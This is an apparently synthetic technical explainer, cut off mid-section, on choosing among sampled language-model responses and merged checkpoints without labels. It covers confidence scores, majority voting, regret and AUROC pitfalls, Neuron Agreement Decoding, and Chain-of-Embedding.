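# Choosing among sampled responses and merged model checkpoints without labelled answers

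## The selection problem and how a score is judged

A large language model writes by random sampling, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Developers therefore often sample N responses to a question, each a complete output with its written reasoning, and keep one. This is called best-of-N selection. Developers face a similar choice between whole models when they combine the weights of two trained models into a new working model, called a merged checkpoint. The mixture can lean towards either parent to any degree, so one pair can yield any number of checkpoints to choose from. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *NEX*, made about 20 from each pair.

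Given a few hundred questions from a task and their correct answers, or labels, it is easy to pick a checkpoint by running every candidate and keeping the one that answers the most questions correctly. Often these labels are unavailable. The task may be new, or marking may need an expert whose time is expensive, as it does for graduate-level science questions. Some tasks also have no answer that a program can compare with a key. For example, two correct programs for the same job may share almost no lines, so checking them requires writing tests and running the code. When choosing among responses to a question, the label is always missing, because someone who already knew the answer would not need a response.

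A score is label-free if it uses no correct answers for the task on which candidates are being compared. Older label-free scores use only the text and its token probabilities. Newer ones, such as the neuron explore-exploit score (NEX), are computed from values inside the network as it generates the text.

### Inside the network

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and represents each token as a vector. The vector passes through a stack of L layers, and each layer changes it a little. The vector for position t after layer l is the hidden state $h_{t,l}$. Within a layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward part (also called an MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer a matrix $W_U$ turns the hidden state into one number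 for every token in the vocabulary V, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities:

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_{t,L})$$

The model draws the next token from $p_t$, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The feed-forward part contains the neurons. In the usual modern design, which is gated, two matrices compute two vectors from the same input, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, each with one entry per neuron. The activation of neuron j is

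$$a_j = \phi(g_j)\, u_j$$

where φ is a smooth function, commonly SiLU, $\phi(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. For large positive z it is close to z, and for strongly negative z it is close to zero, so the gate decides how much of $u_j$ gets through. With $u_j = 2$, a gate value of 3 gives an activation of about 5.7, while a gate value of −3 gives about −0.3. A further matrix converts all the activations into the update that the layer adds to the hidden state. A neuron's layer and its position in that layer identify it, which makes it possible to ask whether two responses used the same neurons.

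Researchers define active neurons differently. Chen, Feng and colleagues record positive activations and keep the 2,000 largest per token. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, rank neurons by how much each contributes to the token the model emitted, so the two papers' counts of "active neurons" measure different things.

### How merging produces candidates

The simplest merge is a weighted average of every weight. Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the weights of the two trained models, the endpoint models, and let λ run from 0 to 1. Linear interpolation is

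$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_B + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A$$

*OckBench* (2025) applies this formula to two variants of Qwen3-4B, a small open model: an Instruct variant that answers directly and a Thinking variant that first reasons at length. The Thinking variant alone averaged 27,238 tokens per response with 22.0% accuracy. The mixture was meant to shorten the reasoning without lowering its quality.

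Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that performs badly, because a neuron at one position in the first has no counterpart at that position in the second. For endpoints that descend from one base model, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that the loss of the interpolated model exceeds the loss of the worse endpoint by at most a small ε. The paper infers from the shared base that the endpoints have linear mode connectivity, meaning that loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, and derives the bound from that. Even if the bound holds, it guarantees only that a merge will not be much worse than the worse endpoint, and it doesn't help in choosing λ.

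Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc instead of a straight line. With Ω for the angle between the two weight vectors and t in the role of λ,

$$\theta_t = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B$$

The SLERP arc preserves length. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, the SLERP midpoint also has length 1, while the linear midpoint has length 0.71. When the angle Ω is small, the two SLERP coefficients approach 1 − t and t, so SLERP and linear interpolation give nearly the same model when the models being merged are closely related. Chen, Feng and colleagues use both methods to expand their families of candidates.

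### Scores that read only the output

Response length, the number of tokens T, is the easiest score to compute, but a person without labels does not know whether longer or shorter is better. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.594 over eight model variants and four benchmarks. Counting length negatively turns this into +0.594, but the paper describes that reversal as post hoc. Among the merged checkpoints in the NEX experiments, however, models that wrote longer responses tended to be better.

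Three other scores measure how confident the model was in its own tokens. The mean log-probability looks at the tokens $y_t$ that the model actually drew:

$$\mathrm{LogProb} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

Entropy looks at the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens that the model did not draw:

$$\mathrm{Ent} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

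Low entropy means that a few tokens hold most of the probability, so selectors that prize confidence use negative entropy. Self-certainty, which *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) introduced for best-of-N, measures the distance of the distribution from a uniform one, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{SC} = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

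Entropy and self-certainty measure different things, as a toy vocabulary of four tokens shows. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08, using natural logarithms. If the last three change to 0.028, 0.001 and 0.001, entropy falls slightly to 0.14, while self-certainty rises to 2.97. Entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it is largely determined by the very unlikely ones, of which a real vocabulary has tens of thousands. Some implementations keep only the most probable tokens, so the definition of "self-certainty" varies slightly between papers.

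Majority voting ignores probabilities and picks the most common final answer among the N responses. Its accuracy is called Cons@N. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) give an example with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time, where voting needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only make voting more likely to choose it. Voting also needs final answers that a program can match, which is why Chen, Wang and colleagues report no voting baseline for their coding benchmarks.

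### Yardsticks

Researchers do need labels to find out whether a label-free score works. They let the score choose blind and then mark the choices.

For responses, the floor is average accuracy (Avg@N), the mean accuracy of all N responses and so the expected result of a random pick. The ceiling is a perfect selector, which finds a correct response whenever the sample contains one. Its accuracy equals the share of questions with at least one correct response among the N. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, expresses a selector's result as the part of this distance that it covers:

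$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{random}}{\text{perfect} - \text{random}}$$

If random choice scores 50%, a perfect selector scores 80% and the method being judged scores 56%, then recovery is 20%. The ceiling can be misleading on multiple-choice tests. With four options and 64 samples, a model that guesses at random will almost always pick the right letter at least once, so its ceiling is near 100%.

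For checkpoints, the floor is the mean accuracy of the candidates and the ceiling is the accuracy of the best one. Papers on the subject mostly report two other numbers. The Pearson correlation between scores $s_i$ and accuracies $c_i$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and around 0 when there is no linear relation. Regret@1 is the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the candidate that the score ranks first. The general form in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is regret@k, which assumes that someone can afford to test the k top-scored candidates and keep the best of those.

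Here are five invented checkpoints and two invented scores:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy (%) | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 60 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 70 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| E | 64 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first score correlates strongly with accuracy (about 0.90), but it ranks E first, and E is 6 points less accurate than D, the best candidate. Random choice would average 56.8%, so choosing E gains 7.2 points, a little over half of the 13.2 that choosing D would gain. The second score has a correlation of about −0.11 with accuracy, but it ranks D first, so its regret is zero. With only five candidates, that may well be luck, and the low correlation is a fair reason not to trust the same score on the next family.

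Correlation and regret can disagree because correlation depends on every candidate, while regret depends only on the selected candidate and the best one. As *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) points out, reordering the candidates that were not selected leaves regret unchanged but usually changes the correlation. *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020) notes that if all models in a pool perform equally, no score can correlate with accuracy, yet regret is zero whichever model is chosen. In the NEX experiments, averaged over 20 pairings of a model family with a benchmark, response length and NEX had similar correlations with accuracy (0.743 and 0.778), but regret@1 was 6.22 points for length and 2.67 for NEX.

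A correlation also depends on what each point represents. Chen, Peng and colleagues sort responses into five bins by score, average the accuracy in each bin and correlate the five averages. Averaging removes the scatter among individual responses, so a score can have a correlation of 0.8 across five bins and still often rank a wrong response above a right one.

### Easy questions and good responses

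Taubenfeld and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence score gives 0.95 to every response to an easy question and 0.05 to every response to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for best-of-N, because it reflects only the question's difficulty and so all the responses to any one question tie. Choosing among them requires within-question ranking, the ability to order responses to the same question.

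AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, can hide a score's failure to separate correct from incorrect responses to the same question. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct response scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one, with half credit for ties, so 0.5 is chance. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct and all ten score 1, while one response to the second is correct and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 when the twenty responses are pooled, but 0.5 within each question.

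Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the identity behind this. If λ now stands for the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both responses belong to the same question, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The twenty-response example has 100 such pairs. Eighteen are within a question, and all of these are ties, so they contribute 9 points. The correct response scores higher in 81 of the other 82, which brings the total to 90 out of 100. As the number of questions grows, λ shrinks quickly. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of the total on average. Their best-performing confidence measure, the gap between the model's first and twentieth choice of token, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.583 for pairs from the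 same question.

Bulut shows that problem difficulty alone can produce a high pooled score. Bulut scored each of 192,315 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the success rate of the other responses to the same problem, ignoring the response's own text, and reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873. Signals from inside the network can also reflect difficulty rather than correctness. Bulut rebuilt a published probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from hidden states, and applied it to the first four tokens of responses to mathematics problems. Pooled over problems, it scored 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough failures to be tested separately, it scored 0.496. A probe trained to distinguish attempts at the same problem did slightly better, scoring 0.556 at token 32, so there was a weak within-question signal. The probe results cover only early tokens in one 7-billion-parameter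 model and don't rule out stronger signals later in a response.

Landesberg measured how much the confusion hurts selection by having a language model grade four candidate replies to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all replies, the model's grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and both replies got the same grade in two thirds of pairs. Recovery was 21.0%. The reference scores rated quality on a scale, so the figures don't carry over directly to mathematics problems with right and wrong answers, but the arithmetic of pooling replies across prompts is the same.

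Question difficulty doesn't distort comparisons between checkpoints, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. But merges of two models lie along a path between them, and if accuracy mostly rises along that path, anything else that rises with it will correlate with accuracy, whatever it measures. Response length is the obvious example when one endpoint reasons at length and the other answers directly.

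## Neuron agreement: choosing the response whose active neurons resemble the others'

Majority voting works only when a program can match final answers, so it doesn't help with most programming tasks. Neuron Agreement Decoding (NAD), which Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed in October 2025, also looks for consensus among the responses, but it compares the neurons active in each response instead of the answers. The main version picks a response whose active neurons resemble those of the others. A simpler version skips this comparison and picks the response with the fewest active neurons.

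### From whole models to single responses

Both versions rely on a definition of active neurons from Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, who used it to compare whole models. Their Model Utilization Index (MUI) is the share of a model's neurons that take part in a set of tasks T:

$$\mathrm{MUI}(T) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{s\in T} N(s)\right|}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here N(s) is the set of neurons active on task s. Cao and colleagues treat the index as a measure of effort, assuming that a more capable model does better with fewer neurons. In the models they tested, better performance went with a lower index, along a roughly logarithmic curve. They also found that more varied data raise a given model's index, so a high index can simply mean that the data were varied.

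*Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the index to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. Newer models in a family generally did better with a lower index. But as the open model OLMoE trained, its index first rose along with its accuracy, and fell only later, while accuracy kept rising. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the index never started to fall. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which puts more emphasis on code than DeepSeek-V2, also had the higher index on MBPP (6.3% against 4.9%). So a higher index can accompany better performance even between models, particularly on code. NAD depends on a relation between one model's responses to one question, which comparisons between models can't establish.

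### Which neurons count as active

For every token that the model writes, NAD scores each neuron by how much it pushed the model towards that token. Let $w_{l,j}$ be the vector that neuron j in layer l adds to the hidden state per unit of activation, and let $e_y$ be the row of the output matrix $W_U$ that belongs to token y. Their dot product is the amount by which the neuron raises y's number before the softmax. The contribution score at position t, where the model writes $y_t$, is

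$$c_{l,j}(t) = \phi(g_{l,j})\,\big(w_{l,j}\cdot e_{y_t}\big)$$

The score treats the neuron's output as if it went straight to the end of the network, so it ignores the effect of later layers. The printed formula also omits the factor $u_j$ that multiplies the gate in a gated layer. If the gate value is 3 and the dot product is 0.1, the score is 0.29. The neuron's direct effect on the token is about 0.57 if $u_j$ is 2 and about −0.57 if $u_j$ is −2, so the score can count a neuron as supporting a token even when its direct effect on that token is negative.

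Chen, Wang and colleagues apply the threshold to each token separately. They take the 64 highest scores from each layer, pool them across layers and keep the top 500. Those 500 neurons are active for that token. The active set of a response is the union over all its tokens, so a neuron counts once no matter how many tokens it was active for.

Each token contributes 500 neurons, so the set never shrinks as the response gets longer. Its final size depends on the number of tokens and on how often later tokens reuse earlier neurons.

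### Four selectors

NAD measures the similarity of two responses by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons active in both divided by the number active in at least one:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}$$

Here are three invented responses with very small active sets:

| Response | Active neurons | Set size | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Sum over the other two |
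|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | – | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 | 0.67 | – | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 5, 7, 8 | 3 | 0.14 | 0 | – | 0.14 |

A and B share four neurons out of the six that either of them uses, which gives 4/6 or 0.67. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried four rules on such similarities and sets:

- Nearest neighbours (kNN) adds up a response's k highest similarities to other responses and picks the response with the highest sum. With k = 1, A and B tie at 0.67.
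- The medoid rule adds up the similarities to all the other responses. It picks A, because A shares one neuron with C and B shares none.
- DBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups points with enough close neighbours and leaves isolated points out. The rule takes the largest cluster and then the medoid within it. With a suitable distance setting, the cluster here is A and B, which tie again.
- The fewest-neurons rule, which the paper calls MinAct, picks C.

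With 64 responses, the nearest-neighbour rule can pick a response from a tight group even when most of the sample is unlike that group, while the medoid has to resemble the sample as a whole. Like voting, all three agreement rules can fail when most responses make the same mistake.

Agreement also depends partly on length. The similarity of two sets can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, so if one response has 40,000 active neurons and another has 80,000, their similarity is at most 0.5, however alike the reasoning is. This favours responses of typical length. Wording probably matters too, because the contribution score refers to the token the model wrote, so two responses that use the same words will tend to share neurons. Comparing NAD with a selector that uses word overlap would show how much wording explains, but the main results use only random choice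 and majority voting as baselines.

### Results on mathematics and science

Chen, Wang and colleagues first noticed the two patterns in responses from Qwen3-4B-Think, the reasoning variant of Qwen3-4B. They sampled 64 responses to each of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024. When they plotted the responses to selected problems by neuron similarity, incorrect responses tended to lie at the edges of clusters. Correct responses also activated far fewer neurons than incorrect ones.

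They then tested the selectors on Qwen3-4B-Think and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which have 4 billion parameters each, and on R1-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Each model wrote 64 responses per question at temperature 0.6. The benchmarks whose answers can be matched were AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems in total) and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table gives accuracy in percent.

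| Model and benchmark | Random choice (Avg@64) | Voting (Cons@64) | Nearest neighbours | Medoid | DBSCAN | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think, AIME | 74.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 70.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME | 51.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think, GPQA | 66.3 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
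| R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 58.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GPQA | 59.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Every selector beat random choice among responses to the same question on AIME, with every model. This is good evidence that the neuron sets carry some information about which response is correct.

The amount of information is harder to judge. One AIME problem is worth 1.7 points, so the gap between nearest neighbours and voting for Qwen3-4B-Think amounts to one problem. Choosing one response per problem at random would give scores on the 60 problems that vary around 74.6, with a standard deviation of up to 5.6 points. The gain of 10.4 points for nearest neighbours is nearly twice that, but the gain of 3.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct is well within what luck could produce. For Qwen3-4B-Think, the authors also first found the patterns on half of these AIME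 problems, so the other models and GPQA are cleaner tests.

The claim that NAD matches majority voting holds for nearest neighbours with the two reasoning models and on GPQA. It fails for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME, where voting solves seven more problems than nearest neighbours. A possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that wrong AIME answers scatter over many values, since answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The correct answer can then win a vote even when half the responses are wrong. The neuron sets of those wrong responses may still look alike, because responses to the same problem use the same vocabulary and often the same method until the error.

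No selector is best in every case. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME, the fewest-neurons selector does best of the four and nearest neighbours ties for last, but on GPQA no other selector ever beats nearest neighbours. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't work out which selector suits which situation. Someone without labels has to choose one in advance, so they can't count on getting the best figure in each row.

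### Results on code

The case for NAD is strongest on code, where voting isn't available. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short programming exercises, and LiveCodeBench v5, which is much harder for these models. They ran only the selected program, and ran it once. They write that NAD "consistently outperforms Avg@64" on code, both in the paper's abstract and in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

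The main results contradict the claim. Four selectors, three models and three benchmarks give 36 scores, and 18 of them are below the average accuracy for the same model and benchmark. With R1-Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, random choice gets 92.1% and the four selectors get between 89.6% and 91.5%. With Qwen3-4B-Think on LiveCodeBench, random choice gets 61.9% and the selectors get between 58.1% and 61.7%. Some scores are higher than random choice. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, for example, nearest neighbours gets 37.1% and random choice gets 34.1%. But averaged over the nine pairs of a model and a code benchmark, nearest neighbours is only about a third of a percentage point above random choice, which is too little to distinguish from no gain.

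The paper also reports two different sets of averages. In the main results, Qwen3-4B-Think averages 61.9% on LiveCodeBench and Qwen3-4B-Instruct averages 34.1%. In the appendix, which repeats the code benchmarks for the early-selection experiment, they average 58.7% and 31.1%. The reported percentages imply about 167 problems, and with 64 responses to each, resampling should change an average by less than half a point, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way. The choice of baseline affects whether nearest neighbours appears to help. With Qwen3-4B-Think it scored 61.7% on this benchmark, which is 0.2 points below the average in the main results but 3.0 points above the one in the appendix.

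### Fewest neurons and response length

The fewest-neurons rule does worst on code. It scores below random choice in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs, and by 1.8 points on average. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, picking the response with the most active neurons. On mathematics and science this was clearly worse than picking the fewest. On code the gap was much smaller, and in some cases the most-neurons rule did better. They suggest that programs have many valid forms and draw on a wider range of knowledge, such as libraries and language conventions, so a high count need not mean that the model was having difficulty. The explanation is plausible, but it means that users have to know what kind of task they have before they can tell whether a high count is good or bad.

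Response length may be a simpler explanation for why the rule works on mathematics. Longer responses almost automatically have larger neuron sets, and longer reasoning is more often wrong. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) describes the length distributions of correct and incorrect responses as overlapping but distinct, and discusses possible causes. Wrong reasoning may reach dead ends and start again. Training can also contribute, because some reinforcement learning methods divide the penalty for a wrong response by its length, which teaches the model to write longer responses when it is wrong. A rule that picked the shortest response would benefit from the same pattern without reading any activations. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not include such a rule in their results.

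The paper reports that on AIME 2024, correct responses had fewer active neurons than incorrect ones after the same number of tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. But question difficulty could produce the same gap if hard problems make the model use more varied neurons from the start. The paper describes no comparison that holds the problem fixed.

Another of their experiments suggests that length partly explains the difference in counts between correct and incorrect responses. When they kept only the neurons with the highest contributions over a whole response, from 2,000 up to 200,000 of them, the two sets of counts overlapped more than they did with no limit. They infer that the weaker contributions contain useful detail. But a limit also restricts how much a long response can add to its count, so one would expect the same result if some of the difference came from length.

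### Selecting after 32 tokens

Chen, Wang and colleagues report that NAD can choose a response after 32 tokens. The model writes the first 32 tokens of all 64 responses, a selector picks one, and the model finishes only that response. On AIME and GPQA, this used 97.6% to 98.8% fewer tokens than writing all 64 responses in full (rounded to 99% in the abstract).

Almost all of that saving comes from writing one response instead of 64, which by itself saves 98.4% of the tokens. For Qwen3-4B-Think on GPQA, all 64 responses to every question took 102.2 million tokens, so one response of average length per question would take 1.6 million. The 63 abandoned beginnings add 0.4 million, which brings the total to the 2.0 million that the authors report for nearest neighbours.

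The alternative with about the same compute is to generate a single response and keep it. Its expected accuracy is Avg@64, which the paper uses as its baseline but lists next to the compute for 64 responses. Early selection uses slightly more compute than generating a single random response, so its value depends entirely on how much accuracy it adds.

On AIME, all four selectors beat random choice with all three models. Choosing the response with the fewest active neurons gained 5.4 points with Qwen3-4B-Think, 6.1 with R1-Qwen3-8B and 10.0 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On GPQA, seven of the twelve results are below random choice and one is equal to it, although the authors write that early selection consistently surpasses random sampling. On code, all four selectors average below random choice with R1-Qwen3-8B and above it with the two Qwen3-4B models.

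The AIME gains for the fewest-neurons rule are the most interesting result in the paper, because length can't explain them directly. After 32 tokens, every response is equally long and 500 neurons have been picked at each token, so the count of distinct neurons depends only on how often the picks repeat. Something about the opening may therefore indicate which attempt will succeed. Even a weak signal can help when there are 64 candidates. Suppose that it separates attempts at one problem only as well as Bulut's probe did at token 32 (an AUROC of 0.556). If the scores of correct and incorrect attempts follow normal distributions, and half of the attempts succeed, then the top-ranked attempt of 64 succeeds a little over 60% of the time. The measured gains are only three to six problems out of 60, so a replication on a few hundred problems would be more informative than any further analysis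 of these results.

Waiting longer before choosing didn't reliably help. The authors tried stopping points from 32 to 16,384 tokens and highlight that nearest neighbours did better on AIME after 4,096 tokens (86.7%) than with full responses (85.0%). They suggest that later tokens add noise, but the difference is one problem, which is too small to need an explanation.

Early selection makes NAD's storage needs small, because it keeps neuron sets from only 32 tokens. Storing the sets of 64 complete responses takes substantial disk space and memory. NAD still requires access to the model's weights.

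### Neuron counts across questions

Two later papers use the same kind of neuron set and report that, across different questions, high counts are associated with wrong answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues re-checked the relation between the number of active neurons and correctness in *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (July 2026). They used MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects with ten options per question. They gave the model each question separately and recorded whether it answered correctly and how many distinct neurons were active. Then they grouped the correct and incorrect cases into 50 bins each and compared the two sets. Incorrect cases had significantly more active neurons (t = −3.57, p < 0.001). When they sorted all the cases into ten bins by neuron count, accuracy generally fell as the count rose, with a slope of −0.0165. If that slope is per bin,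 accuracy drops by about 15 percentage points from the lowest bin to the highest.

This confirms that the count is related to correctness, but not that it can choose between responses to one question. Each case is a separate question, so differences in difficulty alone could produce the result. Chen, Chen and colleagues read it that way and describe the questions with high counts as more challenging. They call a low count "neuron consensus", which can mislead because they compute it without comparing responses.

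They want to detect difficulty. Their method finds unlabelled questions worth sending to a human annotator, so that the annotated examples can go into later prompts. It favours questions with high counts because the model is likely to get them wrong. Even for this purpose, the count doesn't work well alone, so the method combines it with a second criterion, based on how questions cluster by neuron similarity. An equal mix of the two did best for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but average performance for the 4-billion-parameter one was highest when the count had no weight.

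*Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses neuron sets to choose training data. In its method, Neuron-OPSD, a model learns from a copy of itself that sees ten worked examples in its prompt, with answers the model wrote. The method trains on the 20% of questions with the lowest neuron counts. It chooses the copy's examples by using Jaccard similarity to find questions that activated similar neurons.

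The count strongly followed difficulty in their experiments, which used the reasoning variant of Qwen3-4B and SciKnowEval, a multiple-choice science test with four subject areas. Before any training, the model averaged 71% to 80% on the held-out questions, depending on the area, and 92% to 99% on the fifth of the training questions with the lowest counts. Its eight responses to each of these low-count questions agreed so often that majority voting beat the average by at most 0.34 points. The count is therefore good at finding easy questions, but choosing among responses can barely improve accuracy on them.

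Easy questions were not clearly better training data. Chen and Li also trained on the fifth of examples with the highest neuron counts and found no significant difference in performance. They call the count "insufficient" as the only selection rule. Choosing examples by neuron similarity beat choosing random examples from the same subject in chemistry (72.0% against 68.5%) and physics (83.1% against 82.0%), but did slightly worse in biology and materials science. Chen and Li leave open how the neuron count relates to entropy, reasoning length and question complexity.

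## Layer-by-layer signals: Chain-of-Embedding and the deep-thinking ratio

The set of active neurons shows which parts of the network a response used. Two other label-free scores are meant to measure how the model's prediction developed from the first layer to the last. Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), from 2024, treats the hidden states at successive layers as points on a path and measures the path's shape. The deep-thinking ratio (DTR), from February 2026, is based on what each layer would predict if it were the last one, and counts the tokens for which this prediction stops changing only in the later layers.

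### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, wanted to estimate whether a response is correct from its hidden states alone. At each layer they average the hidden states of all the response's tokens. This leaves one vector per layer, from $h_0$ (the token embeddings, before any layer has acted) to $h_L$. Each step from one layer to the next has a length and an angle:

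$$M(h_l,h_{l+1}) = \lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert, \qquad A(h_l,h_{l+1}) = \arccos\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}$$

The simpler of their two scores, CoE-R, divides both by the corresponding value for a direct step from $h_0$ to $h_L$, and subtracts the angle from the length:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l,h_{l+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A(h_l,h_{l+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

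The first terms add up to the length of the whole path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so they measure how indirect the path is. The second terms add up to the total of the angles between successive states divided by the angle between the first and last states. Suppose a two-layer model has averaged states (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). The steps have lengths 2.24 and 2, and the direct distance is 2.24, so the length ratios add up to 1.89. The two angles of 45° add up to the direct angle of 90°, so the angle ratios add up to 1. CoE-R is therefore (1.89 − 1)/2, or about 0.45.

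A high score is supposed to indicate a correct response. Computing the score needs no labels, but Wang and colleagues chose its plus and minus signs using labelled data. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on four of the datasets they later used for testing, correct responses took longer detours and made smaller turns. They introduced a second version, CoE-C, because an unusually large value of one term can swamp the other in CoE-R. CoE-C treats each step as a complex number with length M and angle A, averages these numbers and takes the magnitude of the result.

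They tested both on seven instruction-tuned models and compared them with ten label-free baselines, including entropy, perplexity, the model's stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over the seven models.

| Domain | Best baseline | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.661 (entropy) | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.552 (entropy) | 0.632 | 0.635 |
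| Knowledge | 0.561 (agreement across altered prompts) | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.593 (EigenScore, from the hidden states of several samples) | 0.665 | 0.650 |

Both versions beat every baseline on average, by 3 to 9 points, but CoE-R failed badly with Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics. It scored 0.384, so it ranked incorrect responses above correct ones more often than the reverse, and someone without labels would have had no warning of this. The length term alone scored 0.749 on the same responses, so the angle term favoured incorrect responses strongly enough to outweigh it.

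The results also say nothing about within-question ranking, because Wang and colleagues scored only one response per question.

Later researchers have mostly used CoE as a baseline. Wang and colleagues designed it for whole responses, but *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies it to single reasoning steps from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and still calls it a strong baseline. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) computes it from the key–value cache, the data about earlier tokens that a model already stores while generating text.

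The signal looks weaker on models that reason at length. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) tested CoE-style measures on three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters, with five responses to each problem in science, mathematics and route planning. The length measure had an average AUROC of 0.58 and the angle measure 0.67, and both varied a lot between models and tasks. Three measures that track the hidden state through the reasoning, instead of through the layers, did better, at 0.71 to 0.74. *CoRE* (2025) also tracks the hidden state through the reasoning, using the last layer's state at the end of each step.

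Some of that improvement may come from response length. Vilas and colleagues cut each reasoning trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each. One measure adds up the changes between segments and scores larger totals lower, so it penalises long traces directly. Another divides the distance between the first and last segments by the number of segments, which also favours short traces. The third averages how well each change lines up with the overall movement. For $n$ unrelated changes of equal size, this average is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it too tends to fall as traces get longer.

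### The deep-thinking ratio

DTR rests on a trick called the logit lens. The output matrix $W_U$ normally turns only the last hidden state into token probabilities, but it can be applied to any layer's hidden state to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Chen, Peng and colleagues do this at every layer l for every token position t:

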